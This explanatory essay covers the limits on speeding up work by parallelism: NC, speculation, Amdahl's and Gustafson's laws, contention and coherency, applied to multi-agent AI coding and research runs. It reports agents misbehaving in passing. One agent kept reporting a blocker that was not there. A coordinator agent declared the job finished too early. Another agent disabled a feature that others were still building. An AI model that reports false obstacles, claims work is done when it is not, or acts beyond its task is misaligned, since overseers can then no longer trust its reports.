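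Problems can also be newly proved to be in NC. In June 2026 five researchers posted a proof that *bipartite matching* is in NC. According to *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026), this settled a question open since the 1980s. The problem is to pair off two groups so that everyone gets a partner they accept, or to show that this is impossible. Fast parallel methods already existed, but they used random choices and could fail. The new method makes no random choices and always works. Bipartite matching was never known to be P-complete, so the result doesn't settle whether every problem in P is also in NC.

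Even a much weaker question is open. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition* (Blin, Couto and colleagues, November 2026) reports that nobody knows whether every problem in P allows a *polynomial* speedup, meaning one that grows at least as fast as some power, however small, of the input size. Nobody knows this for the circuit value problem either. The best general speedup with a reasonable number of processors grows with the logarithm of the input size, which is about 20 for an input of a million, leaving out constant factors.

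Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply this to AI. They argue that simulating physical systems, making decisions in sequence and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial, so more parallel computing alone will not be enough for them. They give the example of Sudoku, where several people can fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but each square of a hard one depends on others. Their argument depends on the widely held but unproved belief that some problems in P have no fast parallel method. They note that it concerns the hardest cases, that most cases in practice may split up well, and that a good enough approximation may be easy to compute in parallel. A proof of P-completeness therefore describes how the time grows as a problem gets larger, and doesn't give the length of the chain in any particular job.

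### Starting on a guess

Workers can sometimes shorten a chain by *speculation*, which means guessing the result of a step and starting the next step before the real result arrives. The two steps overlap if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the workers have to throw away the later step's work and redo it. Computer processors have long done this with instructions.

Suppose a chain has many steps of equal length, and each guess is right with probability q, independently of the others. One worker does the next step, a second does the step after it from a guessed result, a third does the one after that, and so on. When they finish, they keep the work up to the first wrong guess. With N workers, the average number of steps they keep is

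1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1) = (1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

If guesses are right 80% of the time, two workers complete an average of 1.8 steps in the time one step takes, ten complete 4.5, and no number of workers can average more than 5. This ceiling is 1/(1 − q), where q is the chance that a guess is right. It has the same form as the ceiling in Amdahl's law, with the chance of a wrong guess in place of the serial fraction. Two workers throw away 10% of their work, and ten throw away 55%.

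Workers can also prepare for every possible result instead of guessing, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no results takes 1,024 versions of the step that follows them. A company with a great many copies might accept this for a short chain, or when a step can only pass or fail. Preparing for every result is no use when the result is a page of text that could contain almost anything.

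Bai and colleagues tested speculation on a single agent's tool calls. Normally a model reasons, writes a call and then waits for the result. In their system, SPORK, a second stream of the same model starts from the same text and guesses the call early, and the software runs it while the main stream is still reasoning. If the main stream then writes exactly the same call, the result is ready. Otherwise the software discards it and runs the right call as usual. This saves time on average if

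(share of turns with an accepted guess) × (time saved on each) > (average extra time per turn)

If the software accepts guesses on 37% of turns and saves three seconds each time, guessing must add less than about 1.1 seconds per turn to save time overall. Even perfect guesses could save only the time spent on tools, which was 16–37% of the total on three tests, so the work could run at most about 1.6 times as fast.

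Guessing a call both early and correctly is hard. On GAIA, guesses at the start of the reasoning had the right tool 98% of the time, but the right details, such as the exact search query, only 7.6% of the time. The details were right 61% of the time after 80% of the reasoning, and 97.5% at the end, when hardly any time was left to save. The system therefore runs a guessed call only once the model gives it a high probability. With all its components, it cut the median time per GAIA question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds and the 95th-percentile time from 132 to 108 seconds. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point.

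Speculation wasted some calls. In a simpler version on 155 database tasks, the software discarded the results of 154 calls, or 317 when a smaller, faster model did the guessing. Discarding a web search does no harm, but a sent email can't be taken back, so SPORK speculates only with tools that read information and change nothing.

If two programmers agree in advance what a function will take in and return, one can write code that uses it before the other has written it. Each subtask in Mieczkowski and colleagues' jobs came with a specification of this kind, so the chains restricted the writing of code less than the software's rules suggest. In one run where agents chose their own subtasks, an agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked on subtask 5, although the code for subtasks 6 to 16 was written and passing its tests.

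## Gustafson's law: larger jobs instead of faster ones

Amdahl's formula and the critical path both limit how soon a team can finish a job of fixed size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl’s Law*, objected that almost nobody outside academic research keeps the size fixed. People who get a more powerful computer usually run a larger problem in about the time they were already willing to wait. For example, engineers who simulate the stress in a beam divide the beam into smaller pieces to get a more accurate answer.

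Gustafson worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which had a machine with 1,024 processors. It ran three simulation programs whose serial parts took 0.4–0.8% of the running time. For these programs, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200, but Sandia reported speedups of 1,021 for simulating stress in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for an unstable fluid flow. The researchers had enlarged each problem as they added processors. The parallel work grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of processors, while the serial work, such as loading the program and reading and writing data, took about as long as before.

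### The scaled speedup

Suppose a survey would take one person 1,000 hours, with 50 spent on planning and 950 on 1,000 interviews of 57 minutes each. The serial fraction σ is 0.05. If a thousand people each do one interview, the survey takes just under 51 hours, and the speedup is 19.6.

The organiser could instead have each of the thousand interviewers do 1,000 interviews. The survey then takes 1,000 hours, as it did with one person, but it covers a million people. One person would need 50 + 950,000 = 950,050 hours to do the larger survey, so the speedup is 950,050/1,000, or about 950.

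In general, let the original job take one worker a time T, of which σT is serial. Enlarge the parallel part N times, so that each of N workers has as much of it as the one worker had before. The team takes σT + (1 − σ)T, which is T. One worker would take σT + N(1 − σ)T. Dividing the second time by the first gives the *scaled speedup*:

scaled S(N) = σ + (1 − σ)N

Gustafson credits this formula, now called Gustafson's law, to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis. Each extra worker adds the same amount, 1 − σ, to the speedup, so there is no ceiling. The table compares the two laws for σ = 0.05.

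| Workers | Speedup on the same job (Amdahl) | Speedup on a job that grows with the team (Gustafson) | Serial fraction of the larger job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 0.52% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 | 0.053% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 | 0.0053% |

### Why the two laws agree

Amdahl's formula gives the time saved on a fixed amount of work, while Gustafson's gives the extra work done in a fixed time. So with a speedup of 950 by Gustafson's formula, the original survey still takes at least 51 hours.

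The laws also use different serial fractions. Planning takes 5% of the small survey, but only 50 of the 950,050 hours that one person would need for the large one, which is the 0.0053% in the last column. The formula for this fraction is σ/(σ + (1 − σ)N). Putting it into Amdahl's formula with N = 1,000 gives a speedup of 950, the same as Gustafson's. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, concludes that the two laws are identical and that the long argument between their supporters came from misunderstanding them.

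Sandia's results show how easily the serial shares of the one-processor and parallel runs get mixed up. The 0.4–0.8% fits the reported speedups only as a share of the time on 1,024 processors. Gustafson's formula then gives speedups of 1,020 to 1,016. On one processor, the serial part of the same enlarged problems would take four to eight millionths of the time. The predicted speedup of 110 to 200 comes from putting the parallel run's serial share into Amdahl's formula, which needs the one-processor run's share.

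### Code repair with 4 to 32 agents

Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, tested AI agents on jobs that grew with the team. They wrote programs with 4, 8, 16 or 32 modules and planted five bugs in each module, such as a swapped operator or a number that was off by one. Either one agent repaired the whole program or a team did, with one agent per module. All the agents ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. A written contract stated what each function had to do, so an agent could repair its module without seeing its neighbours' repairs. No edits conflicted, unlike in another of the paper's experiments. The single agent and the team both repaired every program completely.

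| Modules | One agent (minutes) | Team (minutes) | Speedup, instant checks | Speedup, 60-second checks | Speedup, 300-second checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 15.3 | 4.1 | 3.69 | 2.42 | 1.32 |

These completion times come from a model. Li and colleagues measured how long each agent's call took, assumed that all the agents in a round started together, and counted only the slowest call in each round. They added an assumed time for each stage of checking, set to zero in the two columns of minutes. The model leaves out queueing and delays in handing out the work, so a real team would probably have been somewhat slower.

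The table shows Gustafson's law. As the program grows, the single agent's time grows roughly in proportion, while the team's stays between about 3 and 4.5 minutes, so the speedup rises from 0.68 to 3.69. At 4 modules the team is slower than one agent.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup when the program stays the same and the checks take longer. With 32 modules and 300-second checks, the single agent needs about 25 minutes, including two checks of the whole program. The team needs about 19 minutes, including 15 for three checks that must run one after another. Even if the agents repaired their modules instantly, the team would be only 1.7 times as fast as the single agent.

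The speedups are still far below the 32 that perfect division would give. On the largest programs, the single agent needed about 29 seconds per module. An agent with only one module to repair took a median of 97 seconds, partly because it had to read the task and the program from scratch. The team also had to wait for its slowest member, which took about 4 minutes. The single agent could repair eight or nine modules in that time, so a team of 32 was 3.7 times as fast. At every size, the team also used about twice as much input, measured in tokens weighted by price.

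The team can share some of the checking, because each module agent ran only the tests that involved its own module, while the single agent usually ran them all. Li and colleagues estimate that if every test took a second and the final checks stayed instant, the team would be 7.4 times as fast as the single agent at 32 modules. But the check they assume takes as long for 4 modules as for 32, although the largest programs had about eight times as many tests. If the final checks took longer for larger programs, the speedup would grow more slowly down the table.

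### Two large runs of mostly independent work

OpenAI's run over about 4,000 mathematics problems is close to Gustafson's case, because OpenAI used its computing power to attempt more problems instead of putting more agents on each. Mostly, one agent worked on each problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, and conclude that this is too little to pay for the swarms of 10,000 agents behind earlier results.

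Some of the work could not be divided by problem. Someone had to assemble the list of problems first. Afterwards OpenAI had to sort the manuscripts into 372 groups and, as it explains in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, decide how to publish, correct and cite them. By 10 October, four days after the release, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Computers can check proofs in parallel if someone has written them in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

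Anthropic's search for new enzymes divided up a database instead of a list of problems. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that DNA databases double every four years, and the experts who look through them for oddities cannot keep up. About 950 agents spent 21 hours surveying reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. If all of them were busy throughout, they did about 20,000 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent more than two years.

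Choosing which systems to pursue was harder to divide among agents than examining the DNA. The agents found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Separate agents can score the candidates, but someone has to compare the scores to pick the best 20 before laboratory tests can start.

### When the serial part grows too

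Gustafson's formula requires the serial part to stay the same size as the job grows. Loading a program met this condition at Sandia, but sorting and checking results often don't, because a larger job produces more of them.

Suppose one organiser checks every survey form after the interviews, at 36 seconds a form. For the original thousand interviews, this adds 10 hours to a 1,000-hour job. For a million interviews it adds 10,000 hours, so the survey takes 11,000 hours instead of 1,000. One person would need 960,050 hours, so the speedup is 87 instead of 950. Adding interviewers can raise it to 96 at most, because every 57-minute interview needs 36 seconds of checking. Amdahl's ceiling applies again because part of the work that grows with the job cannot be split.

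Whether the same thing happens in OpenAI's or Anthropic's work depends on how much central effort each result needs. OpenAI published results on only about one problem in eleven, so most attempts created no sorting or repair work. Likewise, narrowing 3,500 candidates to 20 kept most of the agents' finds out of the laboratory. A filter that runs in parallel can keep the central work small even when the search is very large, although it may discard something valuable.

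A larger problem can also have a longer critical path. In many simulations a finer grid needs shorter time steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Halving the grid spacing then doubles the number of steps, so the run takes twice as long even with enough extra processors to handle all the new grid points. Gunther notes that truly linear speedup has proved difficult to achieve in practice.

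### What the extra work is worth

Scaled speedup measures the amount of work done, but the usefulness of the result rarely grows in proportion to the work. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the same month as Gustafson's paper, distinguishes the amount of work from the size of the problem. In many scientific problems, the work grows faster than the size. If it grows with the cube of the size, a thousand times as many processors can handle a problem only ten times as large in the same time.

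Even when a problem really is a thousand times larger, its answer may be only slightly more useful. If one interviewer surveys 1,000 randomly chosen people, the estimate of how many support a policy has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Ten interviewers who each survey 1,000 people reduce it to 1 point. Adding another 990 interviewers reduces it to 0.1, an improvement few readers of the survey would notice.

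Separate mathematical results hold their value better, since one agent's proof about prime numbers doesn't make another's proof in geometry less valuable. But the problems vary greatly in importance. Leech and colleagues count at least three of the 372 results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Anyone choosing sensibly starts with the problems that seem most important or most likely to be solved, so the next 4,000 would probably yield less than the first 4,000. The model produced results on about 9% of its problems, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, though the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

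Some of the value also comes only after people understand the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but has no doubt that some uses would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas in all of them. If people have to do that work, they will have twice as much to read when the number of proofs doubles.

It is too early to know what the extra work on the enzyme search was worth, because nobody has established what the new system does. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, regards the system as essentially what the Copenhagen team had already found and shared with Claude in unpublished form. He did not allege deliberate copying. If he is right, the agents did a great deal of work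 to find something other scientists already knew.

### When only a faster job will do

Extra workers can make a larger job possible in a fixed amount of time. A weather office that has an hour to prepare each forecast can use extra processors for a finer grid and still publish on time. Doing a larger job doesn't help when the job is fixed and the deadline is shorter than its serial part. Suppose attackers will exploit a flaw in a hospital's software in three hours, and repairing and testing it takes six hours of steps that must be done in order. A thousand agents could repair a thousand other flaws in those six hours, but the hospital would still be exposed when the attack came.

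The same is true when all later work depends on one result. Another 950 agents could search another part of the DNA databases and find more candidates in another 21 hours. But they would not find out what the first enzyme system does, which a biologist has to know before turning it into a tool.

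## Contention: waiting for something only one worker can use

Even when a job splits into independent parts, extra workers may speed it up only a little if they have to take turns using something, as four cooks do with one oven. How much this contention limits the speedup depends on how long each worker needs the shared resource and how long each can work without it.

### The machines and the repairman

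Gunther describes contention with a standard model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. A factory has N machines and one repairman. Each machine runs for an average time Z before it breaks down, and the repairman takes an average time S to fix it. If a machine breaks down while he is busy, it waits in line. For AI agents, Z is the time an agent works on its own, and the repairman stands for whatever the agents share, which queueing theorists call the *server*.

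Suppose each agent writes code for nine minutes and then needs the team's only test machine for one minute. A lone agent finishes six changes an hour. The machine can test 60 an hour, so no number of agents can finish more than ten times as many changes as one does. A lone agent spends a tenth of its time at the machine, and this share takes the place of the serial fraction:

σ = S / (S + Z)

The limit on the speedup is again 1/σ.

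The model gives Amdahl's law exactly if all the agents ask for the machine at the same moment and nobody goes back to writing until it has tested everyone's change. A round then lasts Z + NS and produces N changes. One agent would need N(S + Z) to produce as many, so

speedup = N(S + Z) / (Z + NS) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1))

This is Amdahl's formula, even though none of the coding is serial. A queue can therefore produce the same measured speedup as a serial step.

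Simultaneous requests are the worst case, because the whole team stops while the machine handles their changes one at a time. Gunther points out that a team would not stay in step by itself. Even if ten agents start together, the machine releases them one by one, so they come back to it at different times, and from then on some can write while another tests. Keeping them in step requires a rule like the one in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, where no agent continued until the slowest had replied.

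The table shows the speedup for σ = 0.1. The middle column is for writing and testing times that vary at random, following the exponential distribution usual in queueing theory.

| Agents | All ask at once (Amdahl's law) | Random timing | Perfectly staggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |

Staggering requests lets the team reach the limit with fewer agents but doesn't raise the limit. With 100 agents, each one waits about 90 minutes for a minute of testing. The machine still tests one change a minute, so the team finishes as much as it did with 20. Throughput levels off under contention alone. It falls only if each extra worker also slows down the other workers or the server, for example because the workers all have to reconcile their versions of a file.

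### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, ran into a queue of this kind when it tried to build a web browser with many agents. Its engineer Wilson Lin describes how the agents first organised themselves in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). They had equal status and shared one file that listed who was doing what. An agent checked the file, claimed a task and updated its status. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

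Twenty agents sharing a file with a lock slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or never released it. Others failed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without locking it.

For 20 agents, the Karp–Flatt measure gives σ = (20/3 − 1)/19, or about 0.30, if the speedup is 3, and about 0.47 if it is 2. The maximum speedup, 1/σ, would then be between 2.1 and 3.4, so the 20 agents were already close to the most that any number of agents could achieve.

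The calculation is only an illustration. Lin's throughput figure is a rough impression, not a measurement, and his longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts it at one to three agents' worth, which would allow a σ as high as 1. A σ of 0.30 would also mean that a lone agent holds the lock for three minutes in every ten, far longer than it takes to claim a task. Forgotten locks probably caused much of the delay, and they would become more frequent as the team grew, so a σ worked out for twenty agents wouldn't predict the throughput of five or a hundred.

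Cursor next tried *optimistic concurrency control*. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust than the lock, but the project still made little progress. With nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. *Planners* studied the code and created tasks, and could appoint sub-planners for particular areas. *Workers* each took one task, completed it in their own copy of the code and reported back, without talking to other workers. Cursor also added an *integrator* to check quality and resolve conflicts between changes. The integrator became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to go through it, so Cursor removed it and left the workers to resolve conflicts themselves.

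Requiring every change to be free of errors created another queue. One typo could stop the whole team, and many agents would rush to fix the same mistake. Cursor dropped the rule and accepted a small, steady number of errors, which other agents soon fixed. The system then ran for about a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 *commits*, or recorded changes, an hour. In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said the number of agents peaked at about 2,000, with around 300 on each machine.

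Even then, the agents had to wait for hardware. Hundreds of them compiling the program at once overloaded the disk, and tools such as Git use locks that matter little to one person but a lot to hundreds of agents. In a later run, the agents divided the program into many self-contained packages, so they spent far less time waiting for compilation, and throughput increased severalfold.

### What the agents built

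Commits per hour measure useful work only if the commits improve the program. Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). Cursor then repaired the code and added instructions, which Willison followed to get a working browser (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly and mostly correctly, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was switched off because an agent had disabled it while others were still building support for it.

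The code was also hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. It sells code-analysis tools, so it has an interest in finding such problems. It also estimates that the agents wrote the equivalent of 110 person-years of programming. Lin had presented the browser as an experiment never meant for outside use.

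Nobody timed a single agent on the same browser, so the project's speedup can't be calculated. The nearest comparison is a browser made by embedding-shapes, a blogger who had criticised the project. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes directed one agent for three days and got a basic browser in 20,000 lines of code. Cursor's had more than a million. The two browsers may differ in how much of the web they can handle, but clearly by less than the line counts suggest.

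Cursor later made a fairer comparison by having an older and a newer version of its own system rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that with the model Grok 4.5, the old version made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new version's pace. Cursor had to stop it because the agents were mostly interfering with one another. In its most contested file, 1,173 agents had caused 7,771 conflicts. The new version's most contested file had 47 conflicts, and that version passed 80% of the hidden tests after four hours. When a file grew too large, the new system blocked further changes until an agent had split it into smaller ones. Cursor also replaced Git with its own version-control system, which peaked at about 1,000 commits a second.

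### What AI workers queue for

AI workers can queue for several kinds of server besides a locked file:

- *The coordinator.* In one version of Cursor's system, a single agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged it and decided when the job was done. It began to stop at random, do the work itself and declare the job finished too early.
- *The merge queue.* Many teams add changes to the main code one at a time, so that they can check each change against the ones before it.
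- *The test suite.* Slow checks took away most of the team's speedup in the code-repair experiment with 32 agents.
- *Computing hardware.* Agents that do AI research need chips for their experiments, and adding agents doesn't add chips.
- *People.* Someone may have to say what the agents should build, answer their questions and approve the result.

Human review is especially hard to speed up, because a company can start a thousand more agents in minutes but can't hire another thousand experienced reviewers.

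### Human review

Programmers usually propose a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the main code. If an agent writes a change in 50 minutes and a reviewer checks it in 10, σ is 1/6, and one reviewer can keep up with at most six agents. If a better model writes the change in 25 minutes, the reviewer can still check only six changes an hour, and four agents are enough to keep the reviewer busy.

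The agents can start new changes while old ones wait. But ten of the slower agents write 12 changes an hour, and the reviewer checks six. After an eight-hour day, 48 changes are waiting, which is another full day's work for the reviewer.

One company faced this problem after its chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

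The company reached its target largely by letting more changes through without close human attention, not by making reviewers twice as fast. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment about doubled. Even so, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging.

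The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that share is little guide to defects that nobody has noticed yet, or to code that will be harder to change in two years, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the added code. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and in the study's more cautious estimate, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase, not the whole doubling. The company had no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average.

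In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work as far as the *release*, a packaged version that people can install. They compared more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Commits rose by up to 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

Their explanation is that each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and that neither easily replaces the other. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between the two at 0.25. At 1 or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of human effort. At 0.25, even unlimited code raises the next stage's output by at most a factor of (1 − θ)^(−1/3), where a 1% increase in code raises that output by θ%. If θ is 0.5, the gain is at most 26%. The formula assumes that people don't use the time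 they save on writing code to review it.

The two studies are consistent. Pull requests rose about 2.5 times in Demirer and colleagues' data, at least as much as at He and colleagues' company. Most of the loss came after the pull requests, at stages that He and colleagues did not measure.

But Demirer and colleagues did not observe anyone waiting, so a queue for reviewers is only one possible cause. Many of the developers may have had no reviewer and taken time to decide what was worth releasing. The study covers only public projects, and a count of releases misses any increase in what each one contains. The 30% also excludes the effect of unsupervised agents, so the comparable figure for commits is about 140%, not 180%. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately but their total use did not, and faster review alone wouldn't change that if few people want the apps.

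### How much of a job needs human judgement

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that waiting for people will remain a limit even with much better agents. In Liang's model, a job consists of many small decisions. The agent can predict what the person wants for most of them, but a fraction ν are novel, and the person has to make these. The person also spends time checking the output, correcting errors and dividing up the job, and the time spent on each grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

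Suppose a person has to settle the 10% of decisions that are novel, and checking and correcting the agents' work takes as much effort as settling another 5%. A job with 1,000 decisions then takes as much human effort as settling 150 of them. A better agent lowers the 15%, but a job twice as large still takes the person twice as long. The human share acts as Amdahl's serial fraction, so adding agents can't raise the speedup past a fixed limit.

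As Liang acknowledges, the proportional growth follows directly from the assumptions, and the paper's simulations illustrate the model but don't test it. Human effort could grow more slowly than the job if one instruction settled many later decisions, if computers could check the output, or if the agent learned the person's preferences as it worked.

Some results from 2026 look like exceptions. Cursor's agents rebuilt most of SQLite with no instructions during the run, though they started from a manual that had settled many decisions in advance. In OpenAI's mathematics release, most of the results came from a single prompt, even though research mathematics involves many novel decisions. Liang had acknowledged that mathematics might escape the limit, because computers can check proofs. The model fits better where people discover what they want only when they see a draft, as in designing a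 new product.

### Shortening the queue

The simplest remedy is to add servers. If m servers can each handle any request, the limit on speedup rises from 1/σ to m/σ. Cursor did this when it gave each worker a separate copy of the code and let planners appoint sub-planners. Adding servers helps less when they have to agree with one another, as two planners for the same program do.

Holding a lock for less time helps just as much. If each agent keeps a file locked for three minutes in every ten, the team's speedup can't exceed 3.3. If each agent chooses its task first and locks the file only for the second it takes to write its name, the limit rises to 600. Optimistic writes help in a similar way because agents read and think without a lock, but an agent whose write fails has to read the file again and may have to choose another task.

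Batching lets a server handle many requests at once. If a test suite takes 30 minutes, testing changes one by one allows two an hour, while testing ten together allows 20. But one faulty change fails the whole batch, and someone then has to find it, perhaps by testing each half separately. If 2% of changes are faulty, a batch of ten passes 82% of the time and a batch of 50 only 36%. Cursor's tolerance of small errors also leads to a kind of batching. Lin suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and repair whatever is broken before a release.

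Automatic checks take requests out of the queue. If tests and AI reviewers could safely clear four changes out of five, the reviewer in the earlier example could keep up with about 26 agents instead of six. The checks run in parallel, so they needn't create a queue of their own.

Three independent checks that each miss a fifth of the faults together miss fewer than one in a hundred, but three copies of the same model may all miss the same fifth. Cursor therefore used reviewers that ran on different models and saw different parts of the evidence. Lin suspects that this did much to maintain quality in the later runs, but he doesn't report a run without it.

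Programmers disagree about how far to reduce human review. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), while others hold that a person must remain accountable at every step. As a compromise, He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and keep track of the code that nobody has read.

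## Coherency: keeping workers' versions of shared information in agreement

An agent can lose time to its teammates without ever waiting for them. Suppose two agents are building an online shop, and one renames the function that looks up prices. The other read the code an hour ago, so it writes ten web pages that call the function by its old name, and the pages don't work. The time it spends repairing them is coherency overhead, and so is the time it would have spent reading a message about the new name.

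Removing contention often creates coherency work. If every agent has its own copy of the code, none of them has to queue to edit it, but someone has to reconcile the copies afterward. Cursor's lock did the reverse, keeping the task list consistent by making agents queue for it.

### Processors, pairs and late projects

Computer hardware has the same problem. Each core on a chip keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a *cache*, because main memory is much slower. When one core changes a piece of data, the other cores have to discard their outdated copies and fetch the data again if they need it, as Michael Nygard describes in Wide Awake Developers' *Coherence Penalty for Humans*. Caches hold data in blocks, so two cores can slow each other down even when they change different numbers, if those numbers are in the same block.

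The number of pairs of workers who might disagree grows much faster than the number of workers. N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because each can pair with N − 1 others and N(N − 1) counts every pair twice. Five workers form 10 pairs, 20 form 190, and 1,000 form 499,500.

The time this takes depends on what each change requires of the other agents. Suppose an agent takes 15 minutes to make a change, and every other agent needs one minute to read about it. In a team of 16, each change takes 15 minutes of work and a total of 15 minutes of reading, so the team makes changes eight times as fast as one agent working alone. A larger team would be faster, but never more than 15 times as fast as one agent. If every pair of agents instead has to discuss each change for a minute, the 120 conversations take 240 minutes of the agents' time, and the team of 16 is slightly slower than one agent alone.

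Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, made a similar point about people in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Mieczkowski and colleagues open their paper with his best-known sentence, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks admitted that this was an oversimplification. He argued that adding people causes delay because newcomers have to learn the project from people who are already busy, someone has to divide the work again, and a larger team has more pairs who need to talk.

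Nygard likens the kind of problem Brooks described to the one processors have. Half a dozen people in one room may need only a weekly whiteboard session to keep the same picture of the project. A large team spread over several time zones needs documents and presentations. But a team on three continents can manage with little of this if each member runs a separate service and the services exchange data in agreed formats, because only a change of format concerns everyone. Nygard offers this as an analogy, without measurements, though he recalls teams that felt as if they would go twice as fast with half the people.

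### How copies of an AI come to disagree

Copies of a model end up with different information as they read different things. After an hour, one may have found that the database can't store negative amounts, while another is writing code to record refunds as negative amounts.

A message can close the gap, but it takes time and uses context. A short message leaves things out, and the sender may not know which details the recipient needs. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that agreed exactly which lines of a file each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Their edits fitted together, but the program failed.

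*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) found a similar gap when teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and of four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one agent per step, failed all ten runs, always because of rounding. One agent had instructions to pass the tax on unrounded, and the next had instructions to round every figure at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent held both instructions. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run but never settled it.

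Destefanis and Aste also found that when each agent held part of a specification, teams of two, four and eight sent an average of 6, 29 and 71 messages per run. Much of the growth came from agents contacting each teammate for the first time. On a longer task, teams of eight and sixteen both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly wrote to everyone at once.

The amount of reading still grew, because a message to everyone in a team of sixteen has fifteen readers. The eight-agent teams sent about 35 messages to single teammates and 12 to the whole team, which makes roughly 120 readings if every recipient read every message. The sixteen-agent teams sent 12 to single teammates and 34 to the whole team, which makes more than 500 on the same assumption.

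### When agents choose their own tasks

Mieczkowski and colleagues' Experiment 1 avoided most of these costs because software assigned the subtasks in advance. Experiment 2 used the same jobs and team sizes, but the agents chose their own subtasks and sent messages about who would do what. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team took about 14% longer than a single agent.

Sometimes two agents wrote to the same file at once, and one version silently replaced the other. Agents also rewrote files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, and started steps before the work those steps depended on existed. The median run had 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when subtasks were assigned. Agents also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. Larger teams used more tokens without working any faster.

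The self-organising teams' one advantage was that they waited less for slow agents. The slowest reply in a round typically arrived 1.42 seconds after the average one, compared with 2.64 seconds when assignments were fixed. An agent that finished early could pick up work that a slower one would otherwise have done.

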